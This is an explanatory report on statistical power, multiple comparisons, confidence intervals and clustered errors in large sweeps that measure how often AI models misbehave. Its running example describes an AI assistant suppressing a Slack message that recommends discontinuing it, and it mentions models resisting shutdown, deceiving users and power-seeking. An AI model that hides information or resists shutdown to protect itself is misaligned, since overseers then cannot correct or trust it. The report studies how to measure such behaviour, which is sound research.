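# Statistical power and multiple comparisons in large sweeps of AI model behaviour

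## What a behaviour sweep measures and the two ways it can mislead

In a behaviour sweep, researchers run many AI language models through many staged situations and record how often each model does something in particular, such as deceiving a user, deferring to a bad instruction or breaking a rule. They then check whether changing the situation changes how often it happens. Sweeps are a type of AI evaluation, or "eval", but while most evals score a model's answers as right or wrong, a sweep measures what the model tends to do when it could have acted otherwise. Some sweeps are very large. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, used over 600,000 samples from 23 models.

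The effects a sweep looks for are often only a few percentage points, and a model's behaviour varies from run to run. A sweep can therefore miss a real change or show one that isn't real. False changes will appear more often as the number of comparisons grows.

### The parts of a sweep

The *actor* is the model whose behaviour is recorded. A *scenario* is a specific situation the actor faces. Järviniemi and colleagues built one scenario in which an AI assistant picks out the Slack messages that a company's chief executive should see, and one of those messages recommends discontinuing the assistant. The behaviour of interest is suppressing that message.

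A *trajectory* is one complete run of the actor through a scenario, from first prompt to last action. Researchers can run the same scenario as many times as they can afford. A *grader*, which can be a few lines of code, a person, or another language model, then reads each trajectory and marks whether the behaviour occurred. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the attempt a "trial" and the record of it a "trajectory", but this report uses "trajectory" for both because each run gets exactly one grade.

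The *rate* is the share of trajectories in which the behaviour occurs. In *SysAdmin* (2026), a benchmark for power-seeking, a language-model judge flagged 51 runs across 2,800 tasks, a rate of just under 2%. Because a raw count mixes real cases with the judge's mistakes, the researchers then reviewed all 51 themselves and a sample of the runs the judge had marked benign. For simplicity, we assume for now that the grader is always right.

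To learn whether a threat of discontinuation changes a model's behaviour, a researcher runs two versions of a scenario that differ only in the threat. Each version is an *arm*. The version without the threat is the control arm, and the rate of the behaviour in that arm is the *baseline rate*. The researcher wants to measure the gap between the two arms' rates.

The word "family" has three unrelated senses here. A *scenario family* is a group of scenarios that share a base situation, such as the Slack assistant scenario retold with different companies and wording. A *model family* is a set of models from one developer or line, which are likely to behave alike. A *test family* is the set of statistical tests across which a researcher wants to control an error rate, whether or not the models or scenarios resemble each other. One sweep might have five scenario families, six model families and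 a single test family.

Consider a sweep of 20 actors and 5 scenario families. Each pairing of an actor with a scenario family is a *cell*, so there are 100 cells. In each cell, the researchers compare an ordinary prompt with a changed one. Suppose the true rate of the behaviour is 10% under the ordinary prompt and 12% under the changed one. This gap is modest, but over a million conversations it would mean 20,000 extra instances. Suppose also that the researchers collect 100 trajectories for each prompt in every cell, or 20,000 in total.

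### Why two batches from the same model differ

The same model in the same scenario can behave well in one run and badly in the next. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and ICLR's *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* also lists hardware, randomness in the test environment and the evaluation procedure as sources of variation.

An actor with a true rate of 10% behaves like a ten-sided die with one marked face. In 100 rolls, the marked face comes up ten times on average, but it comes up exactly ten times in only about 13% of batches, and counts from 4 to 16 are ordinary. If two people each roll the same die 100 times, their counts will differ by two or more roughly seven times in ten. A gap at least as large as the one between 10% and 12% therefore appears most of the time even when the true rates are the same.

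Researchers have mistaken this kind of scatter for a finding. Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) tested 25 language models on 50 rewritten versions of a set of 100 school maths problems, and described the spread of scores across versions as noteworthy. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) reanalysed the scores, treating each answer as the toss of a weighted coin. One small model, Llama3-8B-instruct, had scored between about 69% and 81% depending on the version, but chance alone predicts a spread at least that wide with 100 questions.

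The *standard error* measures the typical size of this scatter. It is 3 percentage points for a true rate of 10% and 100 trajectories. The standard error of the gap between two such batches is larger, a little over 4 points, because both measured rates vary by chance.

A *confidence interval* turns the standard error into a range. The usual method, which Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) recommends for evals, is to go 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate. An observed 10% from 100 trajectories gives a 95% interval from about 4% to 16%. The 95% describes the method, not any particular interval. If researchers applied the method to many batches, and its assumptions held, 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* finds that the method usually produces intervals that are too narrow when data are scarce, as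 they are with samples this small.

Suppose that in one cell of the running example, the grader marks 10 of 100 trajectories in the control arm and 12 of 100 in the changed-prompt arm. The confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −7 to +11 percentage points, so the data are compatible with the changed prompt doubling the behaviour, substantially reducing it, or having no effect on it.

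### What a significance test adds

The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that changing the prompt makes no difference. The *p-value* is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and all the test's other assumptions were true. For 10 against 12 it is roughly 0.7, the same seven-in-ten figure as for the dice.

Before seeing the data, the researcher fixes a *significance level*, or *alpha*, usually 0.05, and calls an effect "statistically significant" if the p-value is at or below it. Alpha is therefore the chance of declaring an effect when there is none. *Power* is the chance that the test detects an effect of a given size when that effect exists, so the same test can have high power for a 20-point effect and almost none for a 2-point one.

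These definitions are easy to misuse. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 surveys of more than 15,000 people, including professional statisticians and methodology teachers, and found misreadings in every group. A common one is to take the p-value for the probability that the null hypothesis is true, which it can't be because its calculation assumes the null hypothesis. Another is to take a large p-value as proof of no effect, when there may be too little data to tell, as in the cell above.

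Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a p-value tests a whole set of assumptions at once, including the assumption that nobody chose to present the result because its p-value was small. A researcher who runs 100 tests and shows only the three with the smallest p-values violates that assumption, however carefully each test was done.

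### Missing real effects and finding false ones

With 100 trajectories per arm, the observed gap has to reach about nine points before the p-value drops below 0.05. A true gap of two points produces an observed gap that wide only about 7% of the time, so each cell has about 7% power. If the changed prompt raises the behaviour by two points in all 100 cells, the sweep will miss the effect in about 93 of them. A report that a handful of models are sensitive to the change and the rest are robust to it would then be wrong about nearly every model.

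Suppose instead that the changed prompt has no effect in any cell. At an alpha of 0.05, about 5 of the 100 cells will still come out significant, compared with about 7 when the effect is present in every cell. Both counts vary by two or three from one sweep to the next, so we can hardly distinguish the two cases by counting significant cells.

In the maths-problem study, for example, Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models do worse on the rewritten problems than on the originals. A reanalysis in ICLR Blogposts tested the 25 models one by one and found no significant difference for 21, significantly worse performance for three and significantly better performance for one. Taken separately, those tests give little evidence of a general decline. The reanalysis then took one model from each of seven model families and tested the seven together, which gave weak evidence that the decline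 was real. The p-value was 0.047 using the largest model from each family and 0.078 using the smallest.

Low power and many comparisons make each other worse, though they are often treated as separate problems. Suppose the changed prompt has its two-point effect in 20 of the 100 cells and no effect in the other 80. The 80 cells with no effect yield about four false positives. At 7% power, the 20 cells with a real effect yield one or two detections. Nearly three quarters of the positive results are then false, even though every test used the usual 5% threshold. At 80% power, the same sweep would yield about 16 real detections and the same four false positives.

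A study's power still matters after a result comes out significant, because the ratio of false to true positives in a body of results rises as power falls. *The N-Pact Factor* describes the opposite belief as a common misconception. When real effects are scarce, most significant results can be false even with decent power. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* gives the example of testing 100,000 gene variants for links to schizophrenia, with about ten real links and 60% power. A variant that just crosses the 0.05 threshold has about a 0.12% chance of being truly linked. Real effects are rarely that scarce in a behaviour sweep, but they are likely to make up a smaller share of the tests when a researcher tries every prompt change that comes to mind.

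True detections also overstate the size of the effect. In the running example, a cell needs an observed gap of about nine points to count as significant, so any significant cell overstates a two-point effect more than fourfold. *Sample size critically shapes the reliability of EEG case–control findings in psychiatry* reports the same problem in recordings of brain activity. In samples of 30, the average power was about 10%, and 98.6% of the significant features looked more than five times as large as in the full dataset.

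A fixed budget links the two problems, because each additional model or scenario family adds tests and leaves fewer trajectories for each test. If the researchers spent all 20,000 trajectories on one comparison, and the runs were independent, they would detect the two-point rise almost every time.

### Whether it can happen, how often, and what changes it

How much these problems matter depends on the claim. Showing that a model can deceive its user takes far less data than showing that it does so 10% of the time, and showing that a threat makes it do so more often takes even more.

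One genuine case is enough to show that a behaviour can occur, ideally one that others can reproduce. A model with a true rate of 10% has a 95% chance of showing the behaviour at least once in 29 trajectories. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that a reproduced failure settles whether a model is capable of a behaviour in a way that no number of clean runs can, because a model that rarely fails will look clean nearly all the time.

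Adjusting an environment until a model misbehaves is fair for a demonstration, but it can bias a measurement of what causes the behaviour. Suppose a researcher keeps adjusting a scenario that contains a threat until the model misbehaves, and then removes the threat. The behaviour will probably become rarer whatever effect the threat itself had, because the researcher tuned everything else to the version with the threat. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their environments and had to modify them until some appeared. To limit the bias, they tried out their adjustments on randomly chosen combinations of circumstances and randomly chosen models.

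A claim about how often a behaviour occurs requires a large sample of trajectories that nobody has tuned in this way. Estimating a 10% rate to within two percentage points takes about 860 trajectories.

Claims about what changes the rate need the most data and are usually the most interesting. If a model resists shutdown in a contrived scenario, it may have a general tendency towards self-preservation, or a sufficiently contrived scenario may be able to get a model to do almost anything. The rate in that one scenario can't distinguish these explanations. Comparing versions of the scenario with and without a threat to the model helps distinguish them, which is why Järviniemi and colleagues study changes in rates more than the rates themselves.

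Small samples are enough to detect large changes. Anthropic suggests 20 to 50 tasks for the early development of an agent, when each modification tends to have an obvious effect. The required sample grows steeply as the effect shrinks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting a two-point improvement takes about 9 full runs of a benchmark per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. For a single cell of the running example, distinguishing a rate of 12% from 10% with 80% power takes roughly 3,800 trajectories in each arm, where the sweep so far has 100.

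## How many trajectories a single comparison needs

The estimate of roughly 3,800 trajectories per arm comes from a standard formula for comparing two rates. The formula applies when all trajectories are independent, the two arms are the same size and the researcher runs only one test. In real sweeps, repeated runs of one scenario are correlated, which raises the number needed, while running the same scenarios in both arms can lower it. Testing many cells usually calls for a stricter significance level, which also raises the number. The formula is still the place to start because most of these adjustments multiply its result.

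### Deriving the formula

The behaviour has a true rate of p₁ in the control arm and p₂ in the changed-prompt arm, and each arm has n trajectories. A trajectory scores 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The *variance* of that score, which measures how much it varies between trajectories, is p(1 − p), where p is the true rate in that arm. It is largest at a rate of 50% and shrinks towards zero as the rate approaches 0% or 100%. A rate of 10% gives a variance of 0.09, and 12% gives 0.1056.

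Averaging n independent trajectories divides the variance by n. The observed gap is the difference between two independent averages, so its variance is the sum of their variances, [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n. The square root of this sum is the standard error of the gap.

With an alpha of 5%, an observed gap counts as an effect when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The symbol for this threshold is `z_α/2`, with alpha halved because the 5% chance of a false positive is split between positive and negative gaps.

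Now suppose the prompt does make a difference. If the true gap were 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap would exceed the threshold half the time, so the test would have 50% power. For 80% power, the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. This 0.84 is `z_β`, where β is the chance of missing the effect, here 20%.

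The true gap must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Writing out the standard error and solving for n gives:

```
n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²
```

For 10% against 12%, the first term is 2.80², or about 7.85. The two variances add up to 0.1956, and the squared gap is 0.02², or 0.0004. Multiplying 7.85 by 0.1956 and dividing by 0.0004 gives about 3,840 trajectories per arm.

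*Power Analysis for Benchmark Design*, a tutorial from the research firm Sabr Research, uses a slightly different version of the formula. It calculates the 1.96 term from the average of the two rates, because the null hypothesis is that both arms share one rate. For 50% against 52%, this gives 9,806 per arm, compared with 9,803 from the formula above. The tutorial also checks its version by simulation. Its formula gives 4,724 items for distinguishing 85% from 87%, and in 40,000 simulated comparisons of that size, the test found the difference 80.2% of the time.

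### What small effects cost

The table gives the formula's answers for an alpha of 5% and 80% power, to the nearest whole trajectory.

| Control arm | Changed-prompt arm | Gap (points) | Trajectories per arm | Both arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 2 | 3,838 | 7,676 |
| 10% | 15% | 5 | 683 | 1,366 |
| 10% | 20% | 10 | 196 | 392 |
| 50% | 52% | 2 | 9,803 | 19,606 |
| 1% | 2% | 1 | 2,315 | 4,630 |

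Detecting the two-point rise with 80% power in each of the 100 cells of the running example would take about 768,000 trajectories, but the sweep has 20,000. Even the roughly 600,000 samples in the sweep by Järviniemi and colleagues would be too few.

The baseline rate matters almost as much as the gap. Detecting a two-point gap takes about two and a half times as many trajectories at 50% as at 10%, because scores vary more at 50%. They vary even less near 1%, so detecting a one-point rise from 1% takes fewer trajectories than detecting a two-point rise from 10%. But detecting a doubling from 1% takes nearly 12 times as many trajectories as detecting a doubling from 10%.

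Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many trajectories, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. At low baseline rates the increase is slightly less than fourfold, because the changed-prompt rate also moves closer to zero, where the variance is smaller. Distinguishing 11% from 10% takes about 14,750 trajectories per arm, which is 3.8 times the number needed to distinguish 12% from 10%. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* estimates a fourfold increase in benchmark runs, which follows the same rule.

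Raising power also increases the required sample, though by less. Going from 80% to 90% power replaces 0.84 with 1.28 in the formula and adds about a third to the sample, for a total of roughly 5,140 per arm in the running example. A researcher who collects only half the recommended 3,838 per arm has about a 51% chance of detecting the effect.

### The smallest effect a fixed sample can detect

Often the budget fixes the sample and the researcher wants to know what it can detect. The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true effect that a design detects with the stated power, usually 80%. It is 2.80 standard errors, so the same formula works in reverse:

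```
minimum detectable effect = (z_α/2 + z_β) × √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )
```

The unknown rate p₂ appears on the right-hand side as well, because p₂ is p₁ plus the effect. A few rounds of trial and error solve it. For a baseline rate of 10%, the smallest detectable rises are:

| Trajectories per arm | Smallest detectable rise (points) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 14.7 |
| 400 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.1 |
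| 3,838 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 |

Each cell of the running example has 100 trajectories per arm, which is enough to reliably detect an increase in the behaviour only if the changed prompt raises it from 10% to about 25% or more. A decrease would have to bring it down to about 1% to be detected as reliably. A sweep of this size is therefore reasonable for finding prompts that more than double a behaviour or nearly eliminate it, but poor for finding subtler effects, although these will sometimes come out significant.

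Sabr Research makes the same calculation for several well-known benchmarks, assuming that models score around 50%. HumanEval, with 164 programming problems, can't reliably separate models less than about 15 points apart. The figure is 8.8 points for SWE-bench Verified, with 500 software tasks, and 1.7 points for MMLU, with about 14,000 exam questions. These figures are close to the worst case, because variance is highest when models score 50% and the calculation ignores that both models usually attempt the same problems.

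### Choosing the rates before the data exist

The researcher has to enter both rates in the formula before measuring either. A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of the baseline rate. If 10 of 100 pilot trajectories show the behaviour, a 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 5.5% to 17.4%. Detecting a two-point rise takes about 2,400 trajectories per arm at the bottom of that range and 5,900 at the top. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) recommends calculating power for a range of plausible values instead of relying on one guess.

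The researcher should choose the second rate by judging which effects matter. If a two-point rise is the smallest that would change a decision about the model, the researcher should plan for two points. A gap that looks promising in a pilot of 100 trajectories is probably an overestimate, and planning around it leads to a sample that is too small.

Card and colleagues point out that power calculated after an experiment from the observed gap, called "post-hoc power", is only a transformation of the p-value and adds no information. A non-significant result always seems to have had low power, whatever the true effect. The minimum detectable effect doesn't have this problem if the researcher fixes its inputs in advance.

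### How to state the size of an effect

So far we have measured effects in percentage points. Two other scales are common, and an effect that looks small on one can look large on another.

The *odds* of a behaviour are the chance that it occurs divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a rate of 10% means odds of 0.10/0.90, or 0.111. The *odds ratio* is the odds in one arm divided by the odds in the other. A rise from 10% to 12% has an odds ratio of 1.23.

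*Cohen's h*, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, first transforms each rate and then takes the difference:

```
h = 2 arcsin(√p₂) − 2 arcsin(√p₁)
```

The transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On the stretched scale, a rate measured from n trajectories has a standard error of about 1/√n, whatever the rate is. Equal values of h are therefore about equally hard to detect, and 80% power requires about 15.7/h² trajectories per arm. Comparing 10% with 12% takes 3,835 per arm, almost the same as the earlier answer.

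| Change in rate | Percentage points | Odds ratio | Cohen's h | Trajectories per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 1.23 | 0.06 | 3,838 |
| 10% to 15% | 5 | 1.59 | 0.15 | 683 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 2.25 | 0.28 | 196 |
| 50% to 52% | 2 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 9,803 |
| 1% to 2% | 1 | 2.02 | 0.08 | 2,315 |

The rise from 1% to 2% is the smallest in the table in percentage points but the second largest by odds ratio. The doubling would probably matter to someone worried about a rare and dangerous behaviour, but someone counting mistakes in a routine task might reasonably ignore one extra in every hundred.

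Cohen suggested calling an h of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. By that convention, four of the five changes in the table are less than small. An h of 0.2 corresponds to a rise from 50% to 60%, or from 1% to 4%, and detecting it takes about 390 trajectories per arm. A researcher who plans a sweep to detect "small effects" without translating the label into rates would collect about a tenth of the trajectories needed to detect the two-point rise in the running example.

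An odds ratio alone also doesn't show how many trajectories a comparison needs. Detecting an odds ratio of 2 takes about 2,400 trajectories per arm when the baseline rate is 1%, but about 130 when the baseline is 50% and the behaviour rises to 67%. Odds ratios are still useful for comparing models with very different baselines, since a model already at 95% can't rise by ten percentage points. Percentage points are better for estimating how many extra incidents a change would cause. If a report gives both rates, readers can calculate either measure.

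### Where the normal approximation fails

The formula and the usual confidence interval both assume that an observed rate follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, around the true rate. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this for large samples. But the number of trajectories showing a behaviour is a whole number that can't go below zero, and when only a few show it, the distribution of likely counts is lopsided.

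The failure is obvious in extreme cases. If the behaviour occurs in 0 of 100 trajectories, the estimated variance is zero, so the usual interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the behaviour were impossible. If it occurs in one, two or three of 100, the lower end of the interval is negative.

Less extreme cases also go wrong. In *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured the *coverage* of several kinds of interval, which is how often they contain the true rate. They drew 100 true rates at random from between 0% and 100%, and for each one simulated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 observations). They repeated the simulation five times. With 100 observations, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller datasets did worse.

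That 92.5% is an average over all possible rates. For a true rate of 10%, the binomial distribution, which describes counts of independent yes/no outcomes, gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals exactly:

| Trajectories | Usual (normal) interval | Wilson interval | Bayesian interval, uniform prior | Clopper–Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 93% | 93% | 99% |
| 30 | 81% | 97% | 97% | 99% |
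| 100 | 93% | 94% | 94% | 96% |

The *Wilson interval* contains every candidate rate that a test wouldn't reject. It calculates the standard error from the candidate rate instead of the observed rate, so it doesn't shrink to a single point, as the usual interval does, when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. If a behaviour appears in 0 of 100 trajectories, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.7%.

The *Clopper–Pearson interval*, often called the exact interval, also consists of the rates that a test wouldn't reject, but the test uses exact binomial probabilities. Its coverage never drops below 95%, though it is usually wider than necessary.

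The *Bayesian interval* starts from a *prior*, a distribution describing which rates are plausible before seeing the data. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After s occurrences in n trajectories, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s), and the interval is its middle 95%. For single rates, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either this interval or the Wilson interval, both of which take a line or two of code.

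With 100 trajectories and a rate near 10%, switching from the usual interval to the Wilson interval changes little. For 10 occurrences in 100, the Wilson interval is about one and a half points higher. At 10 or 30 trajectories, the usual interval is misleading enough that there's no good reason to use it.

In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the usual interval for a difference between two arms also fell far below its stated coverage in small samples. *Fisher's exact test* is a common replacement. It takes the total number of trajectories that showed the behaviour as given and calculates the probability that chance alone would divide them at least this unevenly between the arms. It keeps the false positive rate at or below alpha, but it is conservative, so it detects real effects less often than it could. To detect a difference between 10% and 20%, Fisher's test needs about 220 trajectories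 per arm instead of 196. For 10% against 12%, the increase is less than 3%.

For small samples, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian comparison. The researcher draws a few thousand random values from each arm's Beta distribution, subtracts them in pairs and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. For the cell with 10 occurrences in one arm and 12 in the other, this interval is nearly the same as the usual one. The method also gives a probability of about 67% that the rate is higher under the changed prompt, but that number depends on the prior. Under separate uniform priors, very large gaps between the arms are quite plausible. A researcher who expects most prompt changes to do little would get a probability closer to 50%.

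When no formula fits, researchers can estimate power by simulation, using a general recipe from Card and colleagues. They write a program that generates thousands of fake datasets with the assumed rates and sample size and runs the planned test on each one. The power is the share of datasets in which the test is significant and the effect points in the right direction. The simulations in the paper took minutes on a laptop, a trivial amount of computing compared with running the models. Researchers who follow this recipe also have to choose the test before collecting the data.

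### Underpowered tests in practice

Card and colleagues gave an early warning that language-model research was neglecting these calculations. They looked at GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests that was then a standard way to rank models, and compared the improvements that papers claimed with the smallest improvements each test could detect. On three of the tests, the typical claim was too small for the test to detect reliably:

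| GLUE test | Items | Average claimed improvement (points) | Minimum detectable effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 1.72 | 5.26 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 0.63 | 1.62 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 0.57 | 1.02 |

They estimated that only 46% of 57 claimed improvements in 14 papers came from comparisons with at least 80% power. Most of the papers reported no significance test. The 46% is a prediction, because they usually had to use other models' results to estimate how large an improvement to expect and how often the two models would agree. The gaps for the three small tests are wide enough that moderate errors in those estimates wouldn't change the conclusion much.

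They also worked through an example close in size to many sweeps, in which a new model is truly two points better than an old one and the two agree on 90% of items. A test with 500 items has about 25% power, and significant results overstate the improvement by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, power is nearly 80%. These samples are smaller than the formula for separate arms would suggest because both models answer the same items.

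Human ratings of generated text had similar problems. Of the surveyed studies from EMNLP 2019, a large conference on language processing, 69% had people rate 100 items or fewer. The most common design had three people rate each of 100 items. With the variation typical of most of the datasets examined, that design was underpowered unless one system beat the other by at least a fifth of the rating scale.

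Studies that repeat a single prompt can use far fewer runs than this. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) examines audits that ask a chatbot the same question several times and count the brands it recommends. Several earlier studies from the same research group used five repetitions. To find out what five repetitions can detect, the paper simulates one model answering one prompt under two conditions, with 20,000 simulated experiments for each design.

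The paper measures effects with *Cliff's delta*, the chance that a random result from one condition is higher than a random result from the other, minus the chance that it is lower. By convention, an effect is large if it reaches 0.474. With five runs per condition, a standard rank-based test had only 15% to 19% power to detect an effect of that size. Ten runs gave 43% to 63%, and reaching 80% took 15 to 25 runs. A medium effect of 0.33 needed at least 30 runs, and a small one of 0.147 needed more than 40. With three runs per condition, the rank-based test cannot reach significance whatever the data.

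Power was somewhat higher with real data. Żatuchin drew small samples from another team's 100 rounds of ChatGPT answers to a political questionnaire. For large effects, median power was 43% with five runs and 80% with ten. The difference may be because this check included every effect above the threshold, some of them probably far above it. The source warrants some caution because its simulation replaces an earlier version's power figures, which the project's code did not reproduce, and because Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells a product based on the method.

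The simulated outcomes are also brand counts, whereas a behaviour sweep usually records a yes or a no. For yes/no outcomes, Cliff's delta equals the difference between the two rates. A "large" effect is then a difference of about 47 percentage points, such as a rise from 10% to 57%, and even a doubling from 10% to 20% falls below the threshold for "small".

With five trajectories per arm, Fisher's exact test is significant only if the behaviour occurs in at least four more trajectories in one arm than in the other. A true rise from 10% to 57% produces that result about 19% of the time, in line with the simulations. A true rise from 10% to 12% produces it less than 0.1% of the time.

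## Why more runs of the same scenarios stop helping

The sample sizes so far assume that trajectories are independent, but repeated runs of one scenario are not. An actor might suppress the message in 40% of runs in one version of the Slack scenario and almost never in another. Running the first version a hundred times gives a precise rate for that version, but it doesn't measure the rate in versions the researcher hasn't written.

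### Differences between scenarios and chance between runs

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in an eval as a random draw from a much larger population. The same approach works for the scenarios in a sweep. Each scenario has its own true rate, x, which is the share of runs that would show the behaviour if the researcher could run that scenario forever. The variance of the scores is then the sum of Var(x), which measures how much the true rates differ between scenarios, and σ², which is the average variance of runs around their own scenario's rate. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these "data noise" and "prediction noise".

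With n scenarios and K runs of each, the measured rate has this variance:

```
variance of the measured rate = (Var(x) + σ²/K) / n
```

More runs shrink only the second term, while more scenarios shrink both. In Miller's example, the questions' true success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so Var(x) is 1/12 and σ² is 1/6. Asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and asking it four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

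Lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, can remove run-to-run noise, but Miller advises against this unless the researcher wants to study the model at the lower temperature. At temperature 0 the model should always pick its likeliest word, so it gives the same answer to a true/false question every time. In the example above, each question's rate would round to 0% or 100%, and the variance between questions would triple from 1/12 to 1/4. Rounding can also bias the result. If a model's decision comes down to one word and it chooses the bad option 10% of the time at the original temperature, it never chooses that option at temperature 0.

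### How many independent trajectories a sample is worth

The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the share of total variance that lies between scenarios, or Var(x) / (Var(x) + σ²). It is 0 if every scenario has the same rate, and 1 if every run of a scenario ends the same way.

For a behaviour with an overall rate of 10%, the total variance is 0.09. If ρ is 0.2, the variance between scenarios is 0.018, so the scenarios' true rates have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. Since rates can't go below zero, the distribution has to be lopsided. If the rates follow a beta distribution, about 29% of scenarios have a rate below 1%, and about 9% have a rate above 30%. That seems plausible for a behaviour that depends on the details of the situation. The 0.2 is only an illustration, though, and a researcher would have to estimate ρ for each sweep.

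Writing both parts of the variance in terms of ρ gives the *design effect*, the factor by which the correlation inflates the variance of a rate measured with m runs per scenario:

```
design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ
```

Dividing the number of trajectories by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent trajectories that would give as much information. For 20 scenarios with 100 runs each, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, so the 2,000 trajectories give only as much information as about 96 independent ones.

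| Runs of each of 20 scenarios | Trajectories | Effective sample size (ρ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 100 | 55.6 |
| 10 | 200 | 71.4 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 96.2 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 99.6 |

The effective sample size can never exceed the number of scenarios divided by ρ, a limit of 100 here. Going from 10 runs per scenario to 1,000 takes a hundred times as much compute and raises the effective sample size by 40%. The same 2,000 trajectories spread over 200 scenarios would give an effective sample size of about 714.

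Ignoring the correlation makes the estimate look far more precise than it is. For an observed rate of 10% from 2,000 trajectories, the standard formula gives an interval from about 8.7% to 11.3%. Allowing for the correlation widens the interval to about 4% to 16%, the same as for 100 independent trajectories.

### Clustered standard errors

Real data rarely come in equal groups with a known ρ. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, a method from the social sciences that estimates the correlation from the data. The researcher multiplies each score's difference from the overall average by that of every other score in the same group. If scores in a group tend to be high or low together, most of these products are positive, and adding them to the usual variance makes the standard error larger.

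Miller applied the method to three tests, using results from Anthropic models. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has the same maths problems in ten languages. The last column below gives the number of questions divided by the design effect, which is the square of the ratio of the two standard errors.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Usual standard error (points) | Clustered standard error (points) | Effective number of questions |
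|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

The correct standard error for DROP is three times the usual one. RACE-H has about a third as many questions as DROP but provides more information, because its questions come from more passages and answers about the same passage are less alike than in DROP.

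When every scenario has the same number of runs, averaging the runs within each scenario and analysing the averages is simpler and gives nearly the same answer. With this method, 20 scenarios give a sample size of 20, however many runs each scenario had.

### What pairing the arms removes

The difference between two arms is easier to measure if both use the same scenarios. The researcher subtracts the control rate from the changed-prompt rate within each scenario, then averages the results. A scenario that provokes the behaviour half the time raises the rate in both arms, so its high baseline mostly cancels out.

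Pairing doesn't remove run-to-run noise, because the runs in one arm are independent of the runs in the other. It also doesn't remove differences in the effect between scenarios. A threat of discontinuation might change a model's behaviour a lot in one scenario and not at all in another.

Miller's sample-size formula for paired comparisons includes both kinds of remaining variance:

```
n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²
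```

Here n is the number of scenarios, δ is the effect to detect, and ω² is the variance of the true effect from one scenario to the next. The run-to-run variances in the two arms are σ_A² and σ_B², and the numbers of runs per scenario are K_A and K_B. Miller writes the formula for two models answering the same questions, but it applies equally to one actor under two prompts.

Miller gives the example of increasing the number of answers per question from 1 to 10 for both models on an eval with 198 questions. The minimum detectable effect falls from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points, a reduction of less than half. With the same inputs, no number of answers would bring it below about 6.6 points, but ten times as many questions, each answered once, would bring it to about 4.2. Miller's value of 1/9 for ω² is a small arithmetic error, since two variances of 1/12 with a correlation of 0.5 give 1/12.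 With the correct value, the effect falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points, which is still a reduction of less than half.

In the running example, suppose the changed prompt raises the behaviour by 2 points on average, but its effect varies across scenarios with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the effects follow a bell curve, the prompt reduces the behaviour in about a third of scenarios. Suppose also that the sweep has 20 scenarios, each run in both arms, and ρ is 0.2 in each arm. The table compares this design with one that uses a separate set of 20 scenarios for each arm.

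| Runs per scenario in each arm | Detectable effect, same scenarios (points) | Detectable effect, separate scenarios (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.5 | 16.6 |
| 20 | 6.4 | 13.6 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 12.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 12.4 |
| No limit | 3.1 | 12.4 |

Pairing helps a lot and only requires using the same scenarios twice. With separate scenarios, even unlimited runs can't reliably detect a doubling from 10% to 20%.

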